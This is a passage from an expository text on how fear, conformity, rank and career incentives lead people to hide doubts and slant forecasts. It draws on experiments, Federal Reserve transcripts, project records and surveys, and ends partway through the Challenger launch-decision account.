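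If people hide mistakes out of embarrassment, they may be overestimating how badly others will react. Becker's Hospital Review's *The 'overblown' fear fueling workplace secrecy* describes research by Kumar, Kardas and Epley in which colleagues often reacted better to a disclosed fault than the person who disclosed it expected. Experience did not correct any such misjudgement in the Amsterdam experiment, where the share of mistakes that workers hid rose from about 30% to 45% over ten rounds. Workers saw after each round how little their managers had punished them. But they never saw what their teammates thought of someone who had admitted a mistake, so an exaggerated fear of looking foolish could have lasted to the end.

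## Meetings: experiments and transcripts

The workers in Sloof and colleagues' experiments decided alone whether to admit a mistake, but people in a meeting hear what others say before they decide. Suppose six people review the release manager's report, and four of them privately doubt that the tests resemble real use. The group could still approve the release without anyone lying or discussing the doubt.

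A meeting might begin with the product director saying the results look good. The next person has a mild doubt, but she takes the director's opinion as evidence against it and says she has nothing to add. Everyone after her sees more people who seem content. One engineer knows that the test folders held a few dozen files, while some customers have millions. Nobody else has mentioned the number of files, so he talks about the topics already under discussion. When he raises it near the end, he sounds hesitant and the director sounds sure. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time.

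### Hearing the others first

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Each student sat in a group of seven to nine, and all the others were working for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds, they gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn came. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but students in these groups agreed with the wrong answer in about 37% of those 12 rounds. About a quarter of the students never agreed with it.

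Agreement with the group's wrong answer fell to about a quarter of its usual level when one other person gave the right answer. It fell by about two-thirds when students wrote their answers down instead of saying them, which suggests that many had not changed their minds. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023 and found agreement of 33%, or 25% when they paid people for correct answers.

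Asch's students could see the right answer, but nobody at a release meeting can see the true failure rate, so it is reasonable to learn from colleagues. As with the managers and investors who copy one another, later speakers may then add no information of their own, even if they care only about being right. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this in 1997 by paying people for correctly guessing which of two urns was in use. Participants took turns to look privately at one ball, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, and then announce a guess. Two matching guesses at the start outweigh any one ball, so everyone after them should repeat the guess. When the early guesses favoured one urn, later participants followed them in about three-quarters of the rounds. The first two balls both mislead one time in nine, and then a group of any size can agree on the wrong answer.

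Jan Lorenz and colleagues found a similar effect with numerical estimates in 2011. They asked 144 students in Zurich the same factual questions several times. When students saw one another's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. If the chair of a release meeting goes round the table asking for failure rates, the answers may all lie between 0.5% and 1% because the first person said 0.7%. An executive might then mistake the range of opinions for an uncertainty interval.

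### What silence seems to mean

The engineer can infer little from a colleague's silence if doubters rarely speak. If half the people in such meetings have a doubt and only one doubter in five says so, the chance that a silent colleague has a doubt is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%, so silence is hardly evidence of agreement. An engineer who believes that four doubters in five would speak up puts the chance at only 17%. Among five silent colleagues, he would expect about one to have a doubt, when two probably do.

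Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for when members of a group share a view but each believes the others do not. James Westphal and Michael Bednar looked for it in 2005 by surveying outside directors of medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, directors underestimated how many of their fellow directors shared their concerns about its strategy. This made them less likely to raise those concerns and made the company more likely to keep the strategy. The survey cannot rule out other differences between boards as the cause, but it concerns real meetings with a lot at stake. Pluralistic ignorance may also help explain why a single ally made such a difference to Asch's students.

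### Facts that only one person has

The engineer's fact about the files is also at a disadvantage because nobody else in the room knows it. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates, one of whom they had designed to be the best. When every member read all the facts, 67% of members preferred this candidate before the discussion and 83% of groups chose him. In another version, they divided up the facts so that each member saw all of the best candidate's faults but only some of his strengths, though the group together still had every fact. Only 25% of members preferred him beforehand, and only 24% of groups chose him after discussion.

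Part of the explanation is chance. Suppose each of four people in a meeting has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up unless all four leave it out, so its chance of coming up is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one person knew. When the facts were divided among members, groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option than when everyone had all the facts.

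Mentioning all the facts may not be enough for a group to decide well, because people tend to judge new information by the preference they already have. Psychologists who compared real groups with individuals found that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if their members exchanged every relevant fact. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore treats discussing information and thinking about it as separate processes, each of which can suffer from too little effort or from bias.

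The experimenters in these studies arranged the facts so that everyone's first impression was misleading. Nobody knows how often this happens at work, and in many meetings the facts that everyone knows probably point the right way. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* adds that laboratory groups usually receive more information than people have in real life.

### Confidence and rank

Confident people also gain standing in groups. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) reported six studies of this. In one, business students marked the names, events and books they recognised on a list that included invented ones. Those who claimed to recognise more of the invented items had higher status in their project teams at the end of the term. In another, the researchers watched recordings of people working together. Overconfident people spoke more, sounded surer and offered more answers, and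 their partners took this as a sign of ability.

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore tested in 2013 whether people lose status gained through overconfidence when the group learns the truth. They found that group members still viewed these people favourably. The models in which exposure deters bluffing assume a harsher reaction.

Someone with the facts may still defer to a person of higher rank. Airline researchers tested this in 1971 by having captains in a flight simulator pretend to be subtly incapacitated during a landing approach. About a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 that involved crew errors. In 31 of them, crew members failed to monitor or challenge a mistake. The captain was at the controls in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains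 and first officers usually take turns. Accident files leave out flights on which a first officer kept quiet and nothing happened, so they cannot show how often silence leads to harm.

A randomised trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) gives better evidence that the senior person's manner matters. In a simulated operation, 55 medical students assisted a surgeon who had encouraged some of them to speak up and discouraged the others. When the surgeon then made a clear mistake, 82% of the encouraged students said something, compared with 30% of the discouraged ones.

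Attitudes to rank also differ between professions. In a survey that Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich published in 2000, 97% of pilots rejected the idea that senior people should be closed to input from juniors, compared with only 55% of consultant surgeons. By then, airlines had spent years training crews to challenge their captains.

### The transcripts that the Fed kept

Most of these experiments involved students with little at stake. The best evidence from a real committee concerns the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. It has 19 members at full strength, 12 of whom vote at any one time, and meets eight times a year.

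Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had typed up the recordings and kept copies. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Economists can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew outsiders would read it. Members had not asked for the change and most did not expect it, so it probably wasn't a response to how their meetings were going.

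Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, first used the event to test this. They modelled committee members with career concerns and compared the disagreement members voiced before and after 1993. In an earlier version (2004), they reported that publication affected members' willingness to disagree about both the interest rate and the likely direction of future policy.

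In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for both a benefit and a cost of transparency. People who expect an audience may prepare better, which they call discipline. They may also avoid standing out, which is conformity. The structure of the meetings helps to separate the two. Members first take turns describing the economy, using remarks prepared over several weeks. They then debate what to do about interest rates, and Greenspan, as chairman, opened this part by giving his own view. Discipline should show up mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

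Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the change with the four years after. The meetings became more like a series of speeches. In the debate on interest rates, the average member spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited 45% more numbers.

Other things also changed in the 1990s, including the economy and the way the Fed edited its transcripts, so Hansen and colleagues compared members with each other. Newer members have more to prove, so career concerns should make them respond more strongly than veterans. The table shows how much a newer member's behaviour changed relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the pre-1993 average.

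| | Discussion of the economy | Debate on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |

Newer members also covered a wider range of topics when describing the economy, but a narrower range when debating interest rates. They became about 3.5% more likely than veterans to voice no disagreement with Greenspan's proposal.

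The figure for disagreement is weaker than it looks, because Hansen and colleagues estimated it from the topics that members talked about. When they used the opinions that Meade and Stasavage had coded, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. They also reran the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990, to see if newer members were already diverging from veterans. Almost none of the results were statistically significant. But the estimated rise in numbers cited when describing the economy was 47.5%, almost the same as for the real change, and the falls in statements and questions were about half as large as the real ones. The increase in numbers cited during the interest-rate debate looks more reliable, because the October 1990 test showed a decrease there.

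Private conversations before a meeting could also make the transcripts misleading, if members moved the real argument there because they knew outsiders would read their words. The chairman did meet individually with governors, who work in the same buildings in Washington. When Hansen and colleagues studied only the heads of the regional banks, the main results became stronger.

To judge whether the committee gained or lost overall, they measured how far the topics that one member raised turned up in what others said later, much as a search engine ranks pages by the links they receive. Newer members became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan. Their influence on him from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the method. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of discipline was at least as large as the harm from conformity, though they did not claim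 that interest-rate decisions improved. The measure shows whether colleagues took up a newcomer's topics, but not whether the newcomer was right about them or open about the limits of the data.

Shortly before he became chairman, Kevin Warsh wanted the Fed to record only the final round of its meetings, in which members explain their votes, according to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026). He thought members hedge when their words will be published because they "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight". The Bank of England adopted a similar arrangement after he reviewed its practice in 2014. It publishes the prepared statements from the second day of its meetings after eight years, but not the first day's debate. Hansen and colleagues favour this division. Donald Kohn, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, told Reuters that publication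 had impeded discussion "to some extent" but had also made members prepare more. In June 2026, as chairman, Warsh declined to say which practices he wanted to change, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*.

Warsh also said that a member who thinks a decision is 60–40 should "argue as if it were 95–5", so that the committee hears the best case for each side. This can work if everyone knows that the speakers are acting as advocates and members give their real odds before the vote. Without those odds, a listener who hears 95–5 from both sides cannot tell that both speakers thought the question was close.

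### Disagreeing aloud and voting yes

The transcripts also make it possible to compare what members said with how they voted. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, did this for 1989 to 1997. In a corrected version of her results, 11.8% of voting members' stated opinions disagreed with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. That is roughly 86 spoken disagreements and 55 dissenting votes. Members without a vote disagreed more often, 19.3% of the time. (Her original figures, 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters, were too high.)

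Meade suggests several reasons why members who disagree in discussion still vote with the majority. A member may think a small difference isn't worth a formal dissent, may fear that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed, or may want to support a chairman who has to defend the decision in Congress. These motives are respectable, but someone who read only the votes would underestimate the disagreement.

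Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, studied 268 meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee from 1966 to 1990, when members did not expect outsiders to read what they said. All members had the same staff forecasts, yet they often wanted different interest rates, mainly because they disagreed about how strongly rates affect prices and jobs. A member whose preferred change was a full percentage point from the committee's average was only about six percentage points more likely to dissent. The chair made more difference, as members were about 12 points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin.

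The committee's decisions followed the chair's preference almost one for one. The chair may still have taken other members' views into account, by talking to them beforehand and proposing something they would accept. But dissenters did seem to lose influence. For each dissent in the previous four meetings, a member's preferences had almost 20% less effect on the committee's decision. Howes and colleagues favour the explanation that the chair punishes dissenters, but they also mention that members may dissent when they can already see the committee moving away from them, in which case the loss of influence comes first. Their summary for general readers, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), suggests that members may disagree more openly as a chair's term nears its end.

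### Groupthink

Many people would call all of this groupthink. The journalist William H. Whyte used the word in 1952, and the psychologist Irving Janis gave it its present meaning in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. Janis wondered how President Kennedy's able advisers could have approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He proposed that members of close-knit groups may come to value agreement over a realistic view of the options, especially if outsiders have no say and the leader states a preference early. They then keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects.

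Janis compared disasters such as the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War with successes such as the Marshall Plan. A serious weakness is that he knew how each had turned out before he looked for symptoms of groupthink. Lumen Learning notes that people who evaluate a decision tend to focus too much on its outcome. Unanimity that would seem like unity after a success can seem like blindness after a failure.

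Tests of the theory have supported some parts better than others. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more facts than teams whose leaders pushed their own view. How well the members knew each other made no difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had people rate historical accounts of government decisions on a standard scale. Faults in a group's procedures were associated with the symptoms Janis described, but closeness among members and stress were not. In 1998 Roderick Kramer used newer historical evidence to argue that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson were making political calculations in two of Janis's main cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

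The role of group closeness was the most distinctive part of Janis's theory, but it has the weakest support. Closeness could even help a group, because people may find it easier to disagree with colleagues they trust. Other parts, such as the effects of leaders speaking first and members hiding their doubts, have held up better and can be studied without the theory.

### How much applies to a project review

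The results on speaking order and divided facts probably carry over best to real meetings, because they depend on arithmetic as well as social pressure. Specialists at a project review may have more unshared facts than students in an experiment do. They also usually know who is responsible for what, which makes it easier to ask the right person. Someone at the release meeting could ask the engineer how the test folders compare with customers' folders, but only if they realised the question mattered.

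Laboratory results on social pressure are harder to apply to work. Asch's strangers had no power over the students' careers, but a product director may have some power over the engineer's. However, a wrong answer about the length of a line hurts nobody, while the engineer may speak up because customers could lose their files. The laboratory results therefore cannot show whether pressure at work is stronger or weaker overall.

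Members of the FOMC have more protection than most employees. A full term is 14 years for a governor and five for the head of a regional bank, and many members have reputations outside the Fed. If they disagree aloud and then vote yes, an engineer whose manager writes his appraisal may not even disagree aloud. But the 1993 change only meant that people outside the room would read the transcripts five years later. The boss was at the table both before and after, so comparing the two periods reveals little about the effect of having one there.

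The closest equivalent at a company would be recording who said what, so that a regulator or a court could read it later. If the Fed's experience is a guide, people would bring more figures and ask fewer questions, and junior staff would change the most. A company could copy the Bank of England by leaving the discussion unrecorded and asking each person for a written opinion afterwards. It would then have no record of doubts that people raised in the discussion but left out of their written opinions. Investigators faced this problem after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Nobody had taped the teleconference the night before, in which engineers at the contractor Thiokol argued against launching, so the investigators had to reconstruct it from charts and witnesses' memories.

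## Field records and surveys from workplaces

Economists can study the Fed because its staff kept transcripts. Most organisations keep nothing comparable, and those that write forecasts down seldom check them later. Jørgensen and colleagues, whose experiment showed that software managers preferred narrow ranges, also tried to find out how well such ranges worked in real projects. Of more than 100 projects in six organisations, about 30% had estimated a minimum and maximum effort for each activity, but only three of these had logged the work in a way that let the ranges be compared with the actual effort. Estimators on the others could not have learned from the records whether their ranges were any good.

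### Forecasts checked against results

The estimators in the three usable projects attached no percentage to their effort ranges, but they meant that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside them. It fell inside for 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities, or 16 out of 49 in all. The estimators were overprecise but not optimistic, since the total effort was within 15% of the estimate in each project, and the activities that missed their ranges, if anything, more often took less effort than expected. In one project, the ranges would have had to be more than eight times as wide to contain 90% of the results, and Jørgensen and colleagues doubted that the project would have accepted such wide ranges.

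Thirteen teams of students did better than the professionals. They claimed 90% confidence, and 62% of results fell inside their ranges. Nobody expected students to be precise, whereas professionals may have felt they had to look skilled. But the students had also taken lessons on overconfidence, so the comparison cannot show that pressure made the difference.

A follow-up exercise suggests that much of the overprecision was sincere. Twenty professionals estimated the hours needed for a project, without knowing that their company had already finished it in about 2,400. All 20 best guesses were too low, and only two of the 20 ranges they gave with 90% confidence contained the true figure. They had no contract to win by estimating low. People may also pay little attention to the percentage. When Jørgensen and colleagues asked four groups of students for ranges at 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confidence,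 the ranges were almost equally wide. An executive may therefore take "90%" in a report more seriously than the person who wrote it.

The largest set of workplace forecasts comes from American finance chiefs. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, researchers at Duke University asked them to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. They gave a low figure and a high one, and judged that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling beyond each, so the range between them should have contained the return 80% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found that only 36% of more than 13,300 ranges did. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past returns spanned 42.2 points.

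The 13,300 forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was forecasting the same return. One crash could make nearly all of them wrong together, and ten years of one-year forecasts amount to only about ten separate tests. Usually only 5% to 8% of invited executives replied. Even in the calmest quarters, though, the executives' intervals contained the actual return just 59% of the time.

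These executives had little reason to show off, since nobody was setting their pay by their answers and about half did not give their names. Their overprecision was therefore probably sincere. Executives with narrow market forecasts also gave narrow forecasts for their own companies' projects. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed executives who answered repeatedly and found that their best guesses were right on average, so the problem was their intervals. According to Benefits Canada, executives whose interval missed widened the next one by about 7.5 points, when good calibration called for another 23.1. Not even those with the longest records became well calibrated.

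### Who gets promoted

Companies may end up with overprecise top executives because they promote people for good results, not for sounding sure. Ben-David and colleagues cite an argument by Goel and Thakor that overconfident managers take large risks and so end up either at the top or out of a job. Suppose a company has 100 cautious managers, who all get middling results, and 100 overconfident ones, whose gambles pay off half the time. If it promotes the 50 with the best results and dismisses the 50 with the worst, everyone it promotes or dismisses will be overconfident, even though it never rewarded anyone for a confident statement.

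Studies that track both forecasts and jobs give more direct evidence. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked the earnings forecasts and job moves of about 12,000 share analysts at about 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They treated a move to a more prestigious house, such as Goldman Sachs, as a step up.

The most accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move up, and the least accurate were 62% more likely to move down. Among equally accurate analysts, those who mostly forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up. As an invented example, if 5 in 100 ordinary analysts moved up in a year, so would about 8 in 100 of the most accurate and 9 or 10 in 100 of the most optimistic. These figures come from different comparisons, so they do not show that brokerages preferred optimists to accurate analysts. Accuracy counted for less when analysts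 covered shares that their own brokerage was helping to sell, and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

Career records cannot show whether the optimists believed their forecasts, because a brokerage that wants optimism can hire sincere optimists, or its doubters can learn to write what it wants. Private messages sometimes reveal what an individual analyst believed. Hong and Kubik mention that Merrill Lynch lost a cautious internet analyst, Jonathan Cohen, and hired the optimistic Henry Blodget. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which Blodget had privately disparaged shares that Merrill was recommending to the public. He later settled civil fraud charges without admitting or denying them.

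Hong and Kubik found evidence that brokerage houses reward good news. They compared point estimates with one another, so their study cannot show whether an analyst who gave an honest range would have done worse.

At the credit rating agency Moody's, pessimism seems to have hurt analysts' careers more than optimism helped them. The companies that Moody's rates pay for their ratings. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, studied 177 Moody's analysts from 2002 to 2011. Analysts one standard deviation more accurate than average were about 60% more likely to have a good career outcome, while those one standard deviation more pessimistic were about 30% less likely. Extra optimism made no clear difference. The researchers judged pessimism partly against a rival agency's rating of the same company, which makes it less likely that the pessimists simply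 had weaker companies to rate. Analysts whose downgrades caused the sharpest falls in share prices also did worse the following year, although a sharp fall suggests that investors had learned something new.

Analysts may bias their forecasts on purpose for reasons unrelated to looking sure, and the bias is not always towards good news. Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, found that brokerages were less likely to demote analysts whose errors were steady, and that some analysts deliberately forecast too low to make their errors steadier. Investors can easily correct a forecast that is always three cents low. Ke and Yu (2006) found signs that analysts biased their forecasts to please company managers, who could then give them private information.

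### Status reports on software projects

Software project managers are more like the release manager, because they regularly report to executives who can affect their careers. The Project Management Institute's code of ethics forbids misleading reports, but *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* describes ample evidence that managers gloss over problems, for instance by exaggerating how much work they have finished.

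*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (Snow and Keil, 2002) distinguishes error, where a manager misjudges the state of the project, from bias, where she slants her report of what she believes. Both can occur in the same report. If a project is 60% finished, a manager might believe it is 70% finished and report 80%. Another manager with the same belief might slant her report downward to 60% and be right by accident.

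Snow, Keil and Wallace studied 56 experienced software project managers. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014), which draws on 14 studies, these managers slanted 60% of their reports, more than twice as often towards optimism as towards pessimism. This is evidence that they slanted reports deliberately, and budgets and market forecasts cannot provide evidence of that kind. But only the managers knew what they believed, so the figure depends on their own accounts.

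The other studies in the article link slanted reporting to career concerns. In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, those with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport. Project managers slanted their reports more when the executive above them had more power over their future. One interviewee said that criticising an executive's favourite project would be "career suicide". Employees were also less likely to report a problem if they had caused it or thought they still had time to fix it.

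Checking on projects seems to reduce biased reporting in some cases and increase it in others. Anandasivam and Premm (2009) surveyed 91 government IT professionals for *Biased project status reports* and found more biased reporting in large, important projects and in those without controls. But MIT Sloan Management Review describes state projects where auditors' suspicion made staff more defensive, so they hid more, which made the auditors even more suspicious.

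Executives who are surprised by a failure may have been warned about it. Consultants warned of many of the problems with HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, before it failed at its launch in October 2013, and White House officials heard about their report that April. But some lawmakers said Congress was told as late as September that the project was on track.

### Low budgets for large projects

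Large construction projects leave better records, because accountants track both the budget and the final cost. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the two for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them, and the average overrun was 28% after inflation. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest estimates should be too high as well as too low, and should improve with experience, yet these had not improved in about 70 years. They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying". They added that final proof would require asking many forecasters about their intentions, as Martin Wachs had done for a few urban rail projects.

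Honest forecasting could also explain the evidence in both arguments. The finance chiefs with the longest records had not become calibrated either, so a lack of improvement does not prove dishonesty. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that one-sided errors can come from the way governments choose projects. Suppose a ministry is considering five rail lines that would each cost €1 billion, and honest forecasters estimate €0.8, €0.9, €1.0, €1.1 and €1.2 billion. The forecasts are right on average, but if the ministry builds the two lines with the lowest estimates, they overrun by 25% and 11%. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, describe the same effect in software, where clients tend to choose the bidders with the most optimistic estimates. The effect is weaker where most proposals go ahead, so it may explain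 some overruns and not others.

Critics, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui in 2018, also object to measuring cost overruns from the decision to build, because projects change afterwards. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings and better pavements to its Blue Line light railway. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already argued in 2002 that promoters leave such costs out at first to win approval. Researchers cannot settle this from the accounts, because adding a cycle path to a bridge costs the same whether its promoters left the path out on purpose or nobody had thought of it.

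About half of the 11,011 projects studied in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) cost more than estimated.

| Project type | Average overrun | Projects more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

They attribute the differences mainly to design. Solar farms repeat one standard part, while nuclear plants are mostly built to order and harder to predict. Dishonesty is therefore less likely to explain all of the differences, though the incentives to underestimate may also vary between industries. Actual results may be worse than those in the table, since organisations that keep and share good records are probably better managed than most.

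A single cost estimate can leave out the risk of a very large overrun. Only 18% of IT projects ran more than 50% over their estimates, but the average overrun was 73%, so those projects must have cost more than 2.7 times their estimates on average. A budget based on a typical project would not cover an overrun that large.

In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), Flyvbjerg treats optimism (which he calls self-deception) and deliberate misrepresentation as complementary explanations. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he argues that misrepresentation is probably the more important of the two in very large projects.

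### Why employees keep quiet

Cost records contain only what somebody wrote down, so researchers have to ask employees about concerns that nobody raised. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Some thought that speaking up would change nothing. Because one occasion was enough to be counted, the study shows that the experience is common, but not how often concerns go unreported.

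James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) interviewed 190 people at a large technology company, then surveyed other workers to test what they had heard. They found that people follow unspoken rules about speaking up, such as not embarrassing the boss in public, not going over the boss's head, and not speaking up without solid data or a ready solution. The last rule is especially damaging when the concern is that the data are poor. An engineer who suspects that the tests are unrealistic may wait to speak up until there is proof, which only better tests could provide.

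Employees may be partly right to be wary of speaking up. Ethan Burris (2012) combined workplace data with experiments and found that managers rated people who challenged existing practice as worse performers than people who spoke up in support of it, and endorsed the challengers' ideas less. The experiments make it unlikely that the challengers were simply weaker employees. Managers tended to see them as less loyal and more threatening. Burris studied disagreement, so a manager who supports the release but gives a wide interval might escape the penalty.

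### When a low error rate is a bad sign

Silence also distorts the statistics that organisations use to judge safety. In a study published in 1996, Edmondson surveyed staff in eight units at two hospitals, while medical investigators counted medication errors by checking patients' charts and asking staff. She had expected better-led units to make fewer errors, but they had higher error rates. An observer who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results then visited the units, and those where he found people most open about mistakes tended to have the highest rates. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report and discuss errors.

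Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first reports 16 errors and the second only 8, so the more dangerous unit looks twice as safe. A manager who rewards low numbers would encourage the first unit to report less. Edmondson could not measure the true rates, and with only eight units she could not rule out other explanations, such as sicker patients who needed more medicines. A high reported rate therefore does not prove good leadership, and a fall in the rate may mean fewer errors or less honest reporting.

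In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reviewed the company's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge how well it was preventing explosions and leaks. The panel found that this had hindered BP's view of the risk, since most workplace injuries have nothing to do with explosions. Workers also told the panel that fear of blame kept some incidents and near misses unreported, and the panel concluded that BP probably had an incomplete picture of safety at its refineries.

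A company can look for unreported problems by comparing reports with events that are hard to hide. If two refineries have the same number of fires, but one reports 200 near misses a year and the other 20, the second probably has a reporting problem.

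## Challenger and Columbia

Accident investigators can often establish who knew what, and when, because they can read an organisation's memos and question the people who wrote them. Official inquiries did this for the American space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, whose accidents each killed all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* appeared in 1986, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003. Before each accident, engineers had doubts about safety that they could not prove were justified.

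### The seals and the cold

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Thiokol built them in Utah as segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments to keep burning gas from escaping. At ignition, the pressure bent each joint and widened the gap inside it, and the rings had to spring outwards in a fraction of a second to keep it sealed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, objected to the design in the late 1970s, but NASA kept it.

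The designers had expected hot gas never to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one of them. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. They calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. That left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in the booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches and never sealed.

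Cold became a concern in January 1985, when a shuttle flew after some of the coldest weather in Florida's history. Thiokol calculated that the shuttle's rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Gas had blown past the first ring in two joints, leaving soot that Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, called "black just like coal". Thiokol then squeezed rings between metal plates and pulled the plates apart to imitate the opening of the joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real booster, the pressure rises in about 0.6 seconds.

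In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that the company could lose a shuttle and its crew. The next month Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing on the damage. They recommended faster work on a solution but said that the shuttle was safe to fly. They did not mention low temperatures in their conclusions.

### The night of 27 January 1986

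High winds stopped Challenger's launch on 27 January, and forecasters expected temperatures in the 20s Fahrenheit overnight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked the engineers in Utah to recommend a safe launch temperature. He told them this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

Thiokol's engineers explained their concern in a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, also at Marshall, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Reinartz later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to tell Aldrich.

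The main conference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold rings would be slower to seal. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he didn't have the data to do so. He knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53°F flight was much worse. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

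Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, disputed the reasoning. He testified that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might have delayed the flight until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said that Thiokol's position appalled him but that he would not launch against its advice.

Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the Utah group muted its line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were persuading nobody. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster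 and a fourth manager made the final decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

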